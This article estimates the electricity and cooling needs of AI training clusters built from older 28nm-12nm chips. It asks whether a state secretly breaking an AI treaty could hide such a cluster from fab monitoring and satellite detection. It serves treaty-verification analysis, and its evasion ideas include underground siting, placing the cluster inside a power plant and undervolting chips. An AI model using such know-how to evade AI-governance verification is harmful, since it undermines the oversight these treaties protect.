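# Power and cooling needs of an AI training cluster built from older-generation chips, and whether it could go unnoticed

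## What is a mature-node training cluster, and why ask whether it can be seen?

A training cluster is a large group of computer chips that work together, often for months, to produce one AI model. In a mature-node training cluster, the chips are made with a manufacturing process that entered production roughly a decade ago or earlier. Anyone free to buy newer chips has little reason to build one, because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. But a government might build one if it had joined an international agreement that limits AI training and wanted computing power that the other members did not know about. It could make its own chips on older equipment, which is easier to get. It would then have to power and cool the chips, and it is an open question whether outsiders would notice.

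### Process nodes and AI chips

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node, and the industry labels nodes with a length in nanometers (billionths of a meter), such as 28nm, 14nm, 7nm and 5nm. A smaller number means a newer process with smaller, more tightly packed transistors, the switches that do the computing.

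The number in a node's name once gave the length of the transistor's gate, but today it is a marketing label. The industry's roadmap puts neighboring gates 51nm apart at the 5nm node and 45nm apart at the 2nm node, so the spacing fell by about 12% while the number fell by 60%. Companies also use the numbers differently. The 10nm processes of Samsung and of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, pack transistors at a density between those of Intel's 14nm and 10nm processes. Learning how much worse a 28nm chip is than a 5nm chip therefore takes measurements of real chips, because dividing 28 by 5 doesn't give the answer.

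The term mature node covers 28nm to 14nm, along with the closely related 16nm and 12nm processes. Leading-edge nodes are the 5nm class and below. The 28nm process reached production in 2010 and the 5nm class in 2020. The 7nm class falls between the two groups and includes some of the best-known Chinese AI chips. According to the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Huawei's Ascend 910B is made on a roughly 7nm process at the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, so using its figures for a 28nm chip would make that chip look better than it is.

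An AI accelerator is a chip designed mainly for the arithmetic of AI models, especially multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's H100 is the usual point of comparison. Engineers could design a new accelerator using what the field has learned since 2010 and manufacture it on an older 28nm production line. The older process would limit how efficient the chip could be, but its actual efficiency would also depend on the design.

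A cluster joins thousands of accelerators with a fast network. GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023, probably came from a cluster of 25,000 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. (Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks computing power.)

### Counting computation and electricity

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with fractional parts. A frontier run, one as large as the largest of its time, takes about 10^27 FLOP in late 2026. A cluster's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the GPT-4 cluster had a peak speed of about 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

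Training runs fall short of peak speed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The share of peak speed they achieve is called utilization. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that sixteen H100s at 50% utilization need 7.3 days to complete 10^22 FLOP.

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization)

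An H100 peaks at 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, which trade precision for speed. Sixteen H100s running at half that speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, so 10^22 FLOP would take them about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

The H100-equivalent, a unit for adding up different kinds of chips, is based on the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* divides a chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's, so an accelerator that peaks at 198 trillion operations per second counts as 0.1. Scher and colleagues start from 16-bit speed. An H100 counts as 1 either way, but a chip that runs no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit would score half as much on Epoch AI's measure as on a plain 16-bit comparison. The unit doesn't measure power use, so 10,000 H100-equivalents of 28nm chips match 10,000 H100s in peak speed but will need much more power.

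Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, in watts. Energy is the total it uses over time, in watt-hours. According to Epoch AI, Seattle uses about 9 million megawatt-hours a year, which works out to an average power of about one gigawatt, or a billion watts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW), or one kilowatt each, including their share of the server. At that rate, the sixteen-chip run would draw 16 kilowatts and use 2,800 kilowatt-hours over 7.3 days. Eight chips at the same utilization would take twice as long, use the same energy and draw half the power. This trade-off matters to anyone hoping to stay unseen, because transformers and cooling equipment must be sized for the power, however long the run lasts.

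IT power is what the servers and network equipment draw. The largest AI data center by this measure in April 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI. Facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is facility power divided by IT power. At a PUE of 1.2, a site with 100 MW of IT power draws 120 MW. KubeDojo's tutorial *The Infinite Datacenter* points out that PUE measures only overhead. A mature-node cluster with excellent cooling could therefore have a low PUE and still draw far more power than a modern cluster of equal speed.

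### Why monitor fabs, and why go around them

Enforcing a limit on training runs depends on an accurate count of chips. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, and they want every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility, meaning one that its government has reported. Existing chips are scattered and have to be tracked down, but new chips can be counted at the fabs that make them, and very few fabs can make the best ones. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, a figure also given in the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most AI accelerators. Inspectors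 at a handful of sites could therefore follow nearly every new frontier chip from the day it was made.

They could also put an upper bound on a fab's output based on its floor area or number of lithography machines, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Scher and colleagues observe that an AI chip lasts a few years, whereas a fab that escapes control can keep producing chips for many more.

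Most of this leverage comes from the leading edge. Mature nodes predate EUV and use deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are older, more numerous and easier to buy. Export controls have kept EUV machines out of China, but SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, are still acquiring DUV tools, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC fabs that work as a single plant, joined by a bridge with an automated track that can carry wafers between them. US regulators treat them as separate plants and have put only one on their restricted list. Wasil and colleagues list local manufacture and the use of older chips among the ways to keep AI hardware out of customs records.

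These cases concern export controls, which restrict what a country can buy, whereas treaty inspectors would be looking at what it makes. The Chinese purchases show that a determined state can get the equipment, but not whether it could run a secret fab with it. A treaty could still cover chips made on a mature node. Scher and colleagues set their definition of an advanced chip at 28nm, so their treaty would cover a 28nm AI accelerator. But older processes would make a violator harder to spot, because many more fabs run them and those fabs have ordinary customers, such as makers of cars and household electronics. High-bandwidth memory would remain a problem, because a violator who could not get it would have to use slower memory, and the chips would probably spend more time waiting for data.

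### The claim under test

There is a common-sense reply to anyone worried about this route. It goes:

1. Older chips need more electricity than newer ones for the same computation.
2. A load that large cannot be hidden.
3. So a state that avoids fab monitoring gains nothing, because the evidence turns up at the data center instead.

Several sources support the middle step. Epoch AI writes that the cooling systems of gigawatt-scale data centers are "large and hard to miss", even from orbit. Scher and colleagues think sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a commentary on a proposed US-Chinese agreement, takes the same view of data centers that use a whole power plant's output. But the practical experience behind these claims is largely with companies that were not hiding their data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier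 Data Centers Hub*, for example, describes a method that combines satellite images with permit documents and hardware specifications, and a secret project would not file honest permits.

Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold. Older chips are less efficient, but the large load follows only if the violator wants a large cluster. A violator who is content with a smaller model, or who can wait several years for a big one, may never draw much power. The efficiency penalty also matters less for detecting very large clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite surveillance reliable above about 10 MW, at least where nobody has tried to conceal the site. If, to take an illustrative figure, mature-node chips needed five times the power of H100s for the same computation, a cluster of 2,000 H100-equivalents would draw 10 MW instead of 2 MW, bringing it up to that threshold. A cluster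 of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be far above the threshold with either kind of chip.

A large load might also escape attention. Wasil and colleagues mention building the data center inside a power plant, putting it underground, and pumping its heat into a large body of water. Whether any of these would work at hundreds of megawatts is an engineering question that can't be answered by asserting that a load that large cannot be hidden.

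Even if the chips use a lot of power and the site is conspicuous, a violator could still gain from building the cluster, because satellite evidence arrives later than evidence from a fab. A fab inspector can raise the alarm before the chips exist. By the time a satellite analyst sees cooling equipment go up, the chips may already be made. Construction can also be fast. xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 cluster in 122 days. Wasil and colleagues ask that verification give warning before a violator has won any meaningful advantage. A state that kept the project secret until its last few months might already have most of what it wanted.

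### Finding, recognizing and identifying

People who say that such a site "could be detected" may mean any of three things. The first is that someone could find it by noticing a large installation where the government had declared no data center. The second is that someone could recognize it as an AI data center rather than some other heavy user of electricity. The third is that someone could identify which chips it holds and what they are computing. Evidence that establishes one of these can be nearly useless for establishing another.

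A row of giant chillers beside a windowless building makes the building easier to find and, according to Epoch AI, likely to be a data center. It is much weaker evidence that the building is used for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which includes data centers of all kinds. Electricity records are also ambiguous, because cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and factories that never stop draw steady power day and night, as data centers do.

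Identifying what a site is used for is harder still, and older chips may help the violator. Wasil and colleagues propose estimating a site's FLOP from its energy use, but the conversion depends on the efficiency of the chips, which an outsider does not know. The difficulty shows even at openly reported sites. New Carlisle led Epoch AI's list in IT power but ranked behind two other sites in computing capacity, Colossus 2 (946 MW and 1.11 million H100-equivalents) and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene (824 MW and 1.02 million). With 28nm chips, the error could be several times larger. An analyst who assumed modern accelerators would overestimate the cluster's computing capacity, and a government could claim to be running ordinary servers, whose load looks much the same from outside. Even knowing the hardware would not reveal what it is used for. Epoch AI acknowledges that it often does not know who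 is using the computing power at data centers it has mapped.

How much an agreement's members need to establish from a distance depends on its inspection rules. Some arms control treaties allow challenge inspections, which a member can demand at short notice based on a suspicion. Under such a rule, finding a site and having reasonable grounds to think it is an AI data center would be enough to send in inspectors, who could read the labels on the chips. Without one, the whole case would have to rest on photographs, heat and electricity records.

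## How much more energy do older chips need for the same computation?

The power a hidden cluster would draw depends on how much energy its chips use per operation. Engineers usually quote the inverse, operations per joule, where a joule is one watt for one second. An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, according to *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023).

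Older chips do fewer computations per unit of energy for two reasons. Their manufacturing process gives them larger transistors, which use more energy each time they switch. Their designs are also older, so their circuits use less efficient number formats or move data further than necessary. A state that can get only old chipmaking equipment has to use the older process, but it can copy recent designs. Comparing an old chip with a new one therefore overstates how much extra energy the state would need because of its equipment.

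Chip design can greatly affect how much energy a computation takes, even without a newer manufacturing process. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young et al., 2017) compares two 28nm accelerators that Google's data centers ran in 2015. Each of the two chips on Nvidia's K80 graphics card had a peak speed of 2.8 trillion 32-bit operations per second and a rated power of 150 watts. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) had a peak speed of 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 75 watts, so it could do 66 times as many operations per joule. The TPU's operations were much simpler, so this ratio overstates its advantage, but none of the difference came from a newer process.

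### What a smaller transistor saves

A logic circuit computes by charging and discharging its transistors and the wires between them. The energy for one full cycle is

E = C × V²

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the transistor or wire holds per volt) and V is the supply voltage. Because the voltage enters as a square, cutting it by 30% roughly halves the energy.

Until the mid-2000s, every new node reduced both capacitance and voltage. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) describes the rules, known as Dennard scaling, under which each generation lowered both to 0.7 of their previous values. Energy per switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it fell to 0.7 × 0.7², or 0.34, of its previous value, a cut of about two thirds.

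Then the supply voltage stopped falling so quickly. Transistors leak a little current even when they are off, and they leak more if the voltage at which they turn on is lowered. Engineers had to keep that threshold up, and the supply voltage with it. *DeepScaleTool* (Sarangi and Baas, 2021) fits curves to Intel's published data to estimate the actual gains from each node. It estimates that moving from 130nm to 45nm cut the energy per operation fourfold, compared with the roughly 24-fold cut that Dennard scaling would have given.

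TSMC's 2019 annual report shows the stall in voltage. The company's chips ran at 1.2 volts on the 55nm process, 0.9 volts at 28nm, 0.8 volts at 16nm and 12nm, and 0.75 volts at 10nm, 7nm and 5nm. Lower voltage therefore explains only a 1.4-fold saving between 28nm and 5nm. The rest must come from smaller capacitance and less leakage. New nodes still help, but by less than they once did. TSMC's 2nm process uses 30% less power than 3nm, according to SemiWiki, and TrendForce (2026) reports that the company expects its A14 generation, due around 2028, to save up to 30% more.

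Two published sources cover the relevant process nodes. *Defying Moore*, an article on 12nm AI chips in *Communications of the ACM*, has a table, and TSMC's 2024 annual report has a chart comparing chip power across nodes. TSMC sets its 55nm process to 1 and treats 16nm and 12nm as a single node. Dividing TSMC's numbers by its 16nm/12nm value makes the two sources comparable.

| Relative power (12nm = 1) | 28nm | 16nm | 12nm | 7nm | 5nm | 3nm |
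|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Defying Moore* | not given | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| TSMC | 4.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

Moving a chip from 12nm to 5nm cuts the energy needed for the same computation by a factor of 2.3 according to *Defying Moore* and 3.2 according to TSMC. The 2.3 may be too low, because *Defying Moore* relies partly on scaling equations that Baas and a colleague published in 2017. When Sarangi and Baas checked those equations on the step from 10nm to 7nm, the equations gave a 9% cut in power, compared with 35% in TSMC's data and 30% from Sarangi and Baas's newer tool. TSMC's figure is also open to doubt, because the company sells the newer nodes and presents the chart as evidence of their environmental benefits.

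The 28nm factor of 4.3 also comes from TSMC's chart, and it is surprisingly large. The drop from 0.9 to 0.8 volts explains a factor of 1.3. Some of the rest is probably due to leakage, because the 16nm generation introduced the FinFET, a transistor shape that leaks far less. Leakage matters most in chips that are idle much of the time. Accelerators in a training cluster are busy day and night, so the factor for them may well be smaller than 4.3.

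### What real chips achieve

The table below uses the manufacturers' ratings for peak speed and power. It leaves out the extra speed that Nvidia advertises for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros.

| Chip | Node | Number format | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Rated power (watts) | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia M40 | 28nm | 32-bit floating point | 7 | 250 | 0.028 |
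| Google TPU (first) | 28nm | 8-bit integer | 92 | 75 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia P100 | 16nm | 16-bit floating point | 21 | 300 | 0.07 |
| Groq chip | 14nm | 16-bit floating point | 188 | 300 | 0.63 |
| Groq chip | 14nm | 8-bit integer | 750 | 300 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia V100 | 12nm | 16-bit floating point | 125 | 300 | 0.42 |
| Nvidia A100 | 7nm | 16-bit floating point | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| Nvidia H100 | 5nm class | 16-bit floating point | 989 | 700 | 1.4 |
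| Nvidia H100 | 5nm class | 8-bit floating point | 1,979 | 700 | 2.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 5nm class | 16-bit floating point | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 5nm class | 8-bit floating point | 4,500 | 1,000 | 4.5 |

From the V100 to the B200, operations per joule rise about 11-fold if the B200 uses 8-bit numbers. Only part of that gain comes from moving to a newer process than the V100's 12nm. The switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers accounts for a factor of 2. The newer process accounts for about 2.3, based on the figures in *Defying Moore*, and Nvidia's other changes account for another 2.3. If TSMC's larger factor for the process is right, the other changes account for only 1.7. In either case, the switch to 8-bit numbers and the other changes together contribute more than the process does.

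Other pairs of chips show the same pattern. The V100 does six times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the P100, although its 12nm process is only a refinement of the P100's 16nm process. The main change was that Nvidia added circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step. The B200 does 1.6 times as many operations per joule as the H100 on essentially the same process.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the P100 performs only 1.3 times as many operations per joule as the M40, although its manufacturing process supposedly cut power by a factor of 4.3, according to TSMC's 28nm figure. The P100 reaches about 10.6 trillion operations per second, or 0.035 trillion per joule. Nvidia ran it at a higher clock speed, which takes more energy per operation, and used much of the chip for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need but AI developers don't. The comparison therefore doesn't disprove TSMC's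 figure, but it suggests that 4.3 is closer to the maximum gain than to a typical one.

The narrower number formats do not require a newer process. An engineer designing a 12nm accelerator today could include 8-bit floating-point circuits, and *Defying Moore* also treats the benefits of such formats as independent of the node. A newly designed chip on an older node should therefore avoid that factor of 2.

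The two specialized chips in the table are very efficient for their age at processing 8-bit integers. The TPU is within a factor of 2.3 of the H100, and Groq's chip is nearly level with it. But integers take much less energy to process than floating-point numbers, which can have fractional parts. Jouppi and colleagues cite an estimate that an 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy of a 16-bit floating-point one. Google built the TPU for inference, which means running finished models, and bought graphics processors for training, which at the time almost always used floating-point numbers.

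Comparing 16-bit work is fairer. Groq's chip then needs 2.2 times the H100's energy per operation. The TPU can handle 16-bit integers at a quarter of its usual speed, or 23 trillion operations per second, so it needs 4.6 times the H100's energy per operation. That figure is for integer arithmetic, and the same chip with floating-point circuits would do worse. On the other hand, Google designed, built and deployed the TPU in 15 months, and 16-bit work was not its main purpose.

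### Could a 12nm design match a 5nm chip?

*Defying Moore* makes the most ambitious claim for older nodes, arguing that a specialized 12nm chip can match or beat Nvidia's 7nm and 5nm products on AI work. If that held for training large models, 12nm chips would have no energy penalty, and there would be no reason to expect extra power use to reveal a cluster built from them.

The researchers first model how much a newer manufacturing process speeds up a chip of the same size. They divide a program's running time into arithmetic, moving data to and from memory, and other delays, which they assume take up 64%, 26% and 10% of the time for language models. Going from 12nm to 3nm makes the arithmetic 14.5 times faster, because 6.7 times as many circuits fit in the same area and each runs about 2.2 times as fast. But the memory is in separate chips, and its speed doesn't depend on the processor's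 manufacturing process. The time spent moving data therefore doesn't shrink, and the whole program runs only 2.9 times faster. Going from 12nm to 5nm makes it 2.6 times faster.

This result depends heavily on how the time is split between arithmetic and memory. If arithmetic took 90% of the time and memory 10%, the same formula would give a sixfold speedup from 12nm to 3nm. The 64% figure comes from BERT, a small language model from 2018, on a hypothetical 3nm chip twice as fast as the H100. The true gap is probably wider than this result suggests, because a slower 12nm chip would spend a larger share of its time on arithmetic and companies that train large models work hard to keep their arithmetic circuits busy.

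A more basic problem for detection is that the model is about speed, not energy. A chip that spends a quarter of its time waiting for memory is slower than its rating suggests on any node, but the waiting doesn't reduce the energy 12nm transistors need to switch. The energy gap is therefore still a factor of 2.3 to 3.2.

The energy claim is based on Galileo, a 12nm accelerator that the researchers designed. They compared two versions of it with Nvidia's chips on MLPerf, a standard set of AI tasks. They compared the larger version, the G5, with the lower-power version of the H100, a plug-in card rated at 350 watts, and gave the G5 the same 350 watts. On average the G5 trained models 1.1 times as fast as the H100, with 3.0 times the power efficiency. The smaller G7 trained models 2.2 times as fast as the A100, with 6 times the power efficiency.

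The researchers simulated the chip but did not manufacture it. They recorded the operations that real AI programs perform and calculated how long Galileo would take to perform them. They estimated its power by adding up published figures for similar components and converting them to 12nm with the 2017 scaling equations. For Nvidia's chips, they used published and measured results. The comparison is therefore between a simulated design, which avoids the compromises that arise in manufacturing, and commercial products. The G5 would do four times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the V100, which Nvidia built at 12nm, and 2.7 times as many as Groq's chip.

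The G5's peak is 590 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against 756 trillion for the H100 card at the same power, so at equal utilization the G5 would need 1.3 times as much energy. Its reported advantage comes from keeping its circuits busier. Across the benchmark tasks, the H100 used an average of 1.9 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, about four times what its peak 16-bit rating implies. A better design could save much of that energy, but several of these tasks involve image or speech models that leave a large graphics processor's arithmetic circuits underused. Scher and colleagues assume that H100s training a large language model reach 50% utilization, which leaves much less waste for Galileo to avoid.

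The G5 did worse than the H100 in training BERT, the benchmark closest to a modern language model. The researchers attribute this to the H100's use of 8-bit numbers and add that 8-bit circuits could help the G5 too. That is reasonable, but their claim about language models then depends on a version of the G5 that they did not simulate.

### What memory does to the comparison

Moving data takes much more energy than arithmetic. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* puts a 16-bit operation at about 0.15 picojoules, sending one bit across a chip at 0.6, and reading one bit from main memory at about 5. Reading a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about 80 picojoules, as much as about 500 operations. To be efficient, an accelerator has to use each number many times after fetching it, and engineers can design for this on any process node. The TPU, a 28nm chip, did it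 by passing numbers between neighboring multipliers in a grid of 65,536.

*Defying Moore* may slightly underestimate memory power. It assumes 6 watts for each of the G5's four stacks of high-bandwidth memory, but at 5 picojoules per bit, a stack delivering 400 gigabytes per second would draw 16 watts. Correcting this adds about 40 watts to a 350-watt chip, which hardly changes the result.

A bigger question is whether the violator could get such memory at all. Epoch AI says high-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's output of AI chips in 2026. Huawei has responded by selling one version of its Ascend 950 that probably uses a slower, more available type of memory. That version moves 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the version with high-bandwidth memory. Huawei aims it at the stage of inference that does the most computation per byte moved. Training also does a lot of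 computation per byte, so slow memory would hurt it less than it hurts a chatbot writing out its answers, but the loss could still be large.

The first TPU shows how much slow memory can limit a chip. To run at full speed, it needed to perform about 1,350 operations for every byte of model data it read. The most common networks in Google's workload required 200 or fewer, which held the chip to about 15% of its peak speed. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that giving it the K80's memory would have tripled the speed it achieved. A chip waiting for data also keeps drawing power. The TPU used 40 watts when busy and 28 when idle. A cluster short of fast memory would therefore use extra energy both because its chips were made with an older process and because they drew power while waiting for data.

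Groq put all of its chip's memory, 230 megabytes, on the chip itself. Each memory access therefore uses little energy, but it takes about 350 of these chips to match the 80 gigabytes of one H100. Moving data between chips takes 1 to 10 picojoules per bit, and the 2.2-fold penalty calculated from Groq's ratings leaves out most of that traffic.

Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University, has proposed bonding memory on top of the processor, using 14nm logic and 18nm memory that China can make itself. According to Geopolitechs, he argues that such chips could perform comparably to Nvidia's 4nm products. He claims 120 trillion operations per second at 60 watts, or 2 trillion per joule, but did not specify the number format, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs*. The chip would be 1.4 times as efficient as an H100 if he meant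 16-bit numbers, but the H100 would be 1.4 times as efficient as the chip if he meant 8-bit numbers. Tom's Hardware also found no evidence that the chip exists or that China could build it with its current technology.

### The tenfold estimate of 2020

*AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives a larger number. In 2020 Saif Khan and Alexander Mann modeled the cost of buying and running a chip made on each node. They concluded that older AI chips meant overall costs and slowdowns at least ten times greater than the newest ones, mainly because of their electricity use. The purchase price gave buyers little reason to upgrade, since a chip in the same model cost $233 at 7nm and $238 at 5nm, according to CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*.

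People sometimes apply the tenfold figure, which had some influence on the debate over export controls, too broadly, to any chip that is not leading-edge. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan 2020) gives the same factor for "state-of-the-art" chips over a three-year life, but it defines state-of-the-art as 16nm and below, so 16nm and 12nm chips were on the favorable side of the comparison. The estimate also concerns total cost, so it can't be used as an energy penalty. It has still held up fairly well as a rough guide to 28nm, since TSMC's chart implies that a chip would need about 14 times as much power at 28nm as at 5nm.

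### Low and high penalties

The ranges below give the energy a chip uses per operation relative to an H100 working with 8-bit numbers, at equal utilization. Relative to a B200, the ranges are 1.6 times as high, because the B200 is 1.6 times as efficient as the H100.

| Process | Low, against H100 | High, against H100 | Low, against B200 | High, against B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12nm to 16nm | 2 | 7 | 3 | 11 |
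| 28nm | 5 | 30 | 8 | 48 |

The low figure for 12nm to 16nm assumes a new, specialized chip with 8-bit floating-point circuits. Groq's 2.2 and the process factor of 2.3 both support a value near 2. Galileo's 1.3 is lower, but relying on it seems unwise because no chip built on these nodes has approached that efficiency. The high figure assumes a state that can at best copy the V100, using only 16-bit numbers.

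There is less evidence for 28nm chips. The low figure rounds up the TPU's 4.6 for 16-bit integers and assumes that a decade of design experience would offset the extra energy used by floating-point circuits. The high figure is the V100's penalty multiplied by TSMC's factor of 4.3. An H100 design moved to 28nm without other changes would fall between the two, at about 14. Old M40 cards would be far above the range, at about 100 times the H100's energy, but a state with its own fab would have no reason to reproduce them. Huawei's chips belong in neither row, since even those in its Horinger data center are 7nm-class.

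These penalties apply only to the chips. Servers add overhead, which is proportionally larger for weaker chips. Google's server with four TPUs was rated at 861 watts, of which the TPUs accounted for only 300. Attaching more accelerators to each host could reduce the overhead's share.

Older chips will keep falling further behind the newest ones in energy efficiency. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that the best AI chips have improved by about 40% a year, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found an annual gain of 34% for whole systems, almost all of it from better chips. Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. A given training run would still take the same amount of electricity on 28nm chips, but it would take less on newer ones.

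A violator could also reduce the penalty by lowering the chips' voltage, because switching energy depends on the square of the voltage. Running a 12nm chip at 0.6 volts instead of 0.8 would cut its switching energy by 44%. The chip would run more slowly, so the cluster would need more chips to finish on time. In the Galileo simulations, energy per operation varied sixfold across designs with different clock speeds and layouts. A state with its own mature-node fab might find it easier to make more chips than to draw more power undetected, so using more, slower chips could be worthwhile.

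## How much electricity would it take to match a frontier training run?

A training run of 10^27 FLOP, finished in 100 days, takes about 0.15 gigawatts (GW) on Nvidia B200s. The same run takes about 1.7 GW on V100s, which Nvidia made at 12nm, and about 25 GW on 28nm M40s. A new 12nm chip designed as well as the B200 might need only 0.36 GW. Clusters of V100s, M40s or new 12nm chips are all mature-node clusters, but the M40 cluster draws about 70 times as much power as the one built from new 12nm chips.

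### Three runs to match

OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, according to Epoch AI. The New York Times reported in October 2026, in "What Are Data Centers Doing? A Mind-Boggling Amount of Math", that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27. In *AI*, a newsletter post about the article, Parekh (2026) notes that the Times based its numbers on Epoch AI's estimates. Those estimates start at 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP for GPT-1 in 2018, so training compute grew about fifty million times in the eight years between GPT-1 and GPT-6 Astra.

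The Astra figure is an outside estimate, and Epoch AI's own summary of its findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. In July, Ostrovsky (2026) put recent frontier runs at only around 10^26 FLOP in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. Readers who distrust the Astra figure can use Grok 4 as the target and halve the results for 10^27 FLOP.

The power these runs drew is better known. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) gives 22 MW for GPT-4 and about 150 MW for Grok 3 and Grok 4, which xAI trained at its Colossus site in Memphis on at least 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI prepared the paper under contract for EPRI, a nonprofit that does research for the electricity industry, so agreement between EPRI's and Epoch's figures is not independent confirmation. The Chinese company DeepSeek needed only around 3 MW to train DeepSeek-V3, which matched Meta's Llama 3 405B on benchmarks with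 about a tenth of the computation.

### From FLOP to megawatts

The calculation takes two lines:

energy = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per joule × utilization) × server overhead × PUE

average power = energy ÷ duration

The division in the first line gives the energy the accelerators use. Server overhead is the IT power divided by the accelerators' rated power. It covers the network, the server fans and the ordinary processors that coordinate the work. PUE then adds the building's cooling and electrical losses.

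EPRI finds that most large training runs reach 30–40% utilization, so 35% is a fair midpoint. It also puts the PUE of large AI data centers at 1.1 to 1.3, so 1.2 is reasonable for a competent builder. A duration of 100 days is typical. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days, Llama 3 405B took 90, and Grok 3 may have taken about 120.

Server overhead is harder to estimate. A standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts for each 700-watt chip, an overhead factor of 1.82. The estimates here use 1.74. With a PUE of 1.2, this gives 1,460 watts of facility power per H100, close to the 1,500 watts that EPRI reports for large clusters and well above the one kilowatt that Koopmanschap and Barten allow. It may be a little low, because Epoch AI's *AI energy use* attributes about 40% of an AI data center's power to the accelerators, while these inputs imply 48%. If 40% is right, every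 result below should be a fifth higher.

For the B200, which peaks at 4.5 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule, the arithmetic runs as follows:

1. 10^27 ÷ (4.5 × 10^12 × 0.35) = 6.3 × 10^14 joules at the chips.
2. 6.3 × 10^14 × 1.74 × 1.2 = 1.3 × 10^15 joules for the whole site, or about 370 gigawatt-hours (GWh).
3. 370 GWh ÷ 2,400 hours = about 0.15 GW.

### Does the formula reproduce real runs?

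For GPT-4, assuming A100s running 16-bit numbers for 95 days, the formula gives 19 MW, reasonably close to EPRI's 22 MW. Most of the gap comes from utilization. A cluster of 25,000 A100s would have needed to run at about 31% of peak speed to finish training GPT-4 in 95 days, and using that figure in the formula raises the result to 21 MW.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours (one H100 running for one hour) and 310 GWh of electricity. The formula, using the H100's 8-bit speed, gives 293 GWh. The results are close partly by luck, because two differences nearly cancel. Epoch AI's figures work out to 1,260 watts per H100 and about 29% of peak 8-bit speed, while the formula uses 1,460 watts and 35%.

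GPT-6 Astra's training run provides a looser check on the formula. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The GPUs were Grace Blackwells, the same generation as the B200. By the formula, 10^27 FLOP in 100 days needs 73,000 B200s working with 8-bit numbers, or 147,000 with 16-bit numbers. Given Brockman's figure, the run could have mixed the two formats, but it could also have taken more or less than 100 days. At 2.1 kilowatts of facility power per chip, 100,000 B200s would draw about 0.21 GW.

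The 0.15 GW figure for B200s is a little optimistic. It assumes that 8-bit arithmetic doubles the useful work per joule, as the chip's ratings indicate, but EPRI doubts that developers will get the full doubling in practice. With 16-bit numbers throughout, the B200 cluster would draw 0.31 GW.

### The same runs on older chips

The next table applies the formula to three training runs and five chips, assuming 100 days, 35% utilization, an overhead of 1.74 and a PUE of 1.2 in every case. The results are calculated from the chips' ratings and are not published estimates.

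| Chip | Node | Chips needed for 10^27 FLOP | Facility power, GPT-4 | Facility power, Grok 4 | Facility power, 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200, 8-bit | 5nm class | 73,000 | 3 MW | 77 MW | 0.15 GW |
| H100, 8-bit | 5nm class | 167,000 | 5 MW | 122 MW | 0.24 GW |
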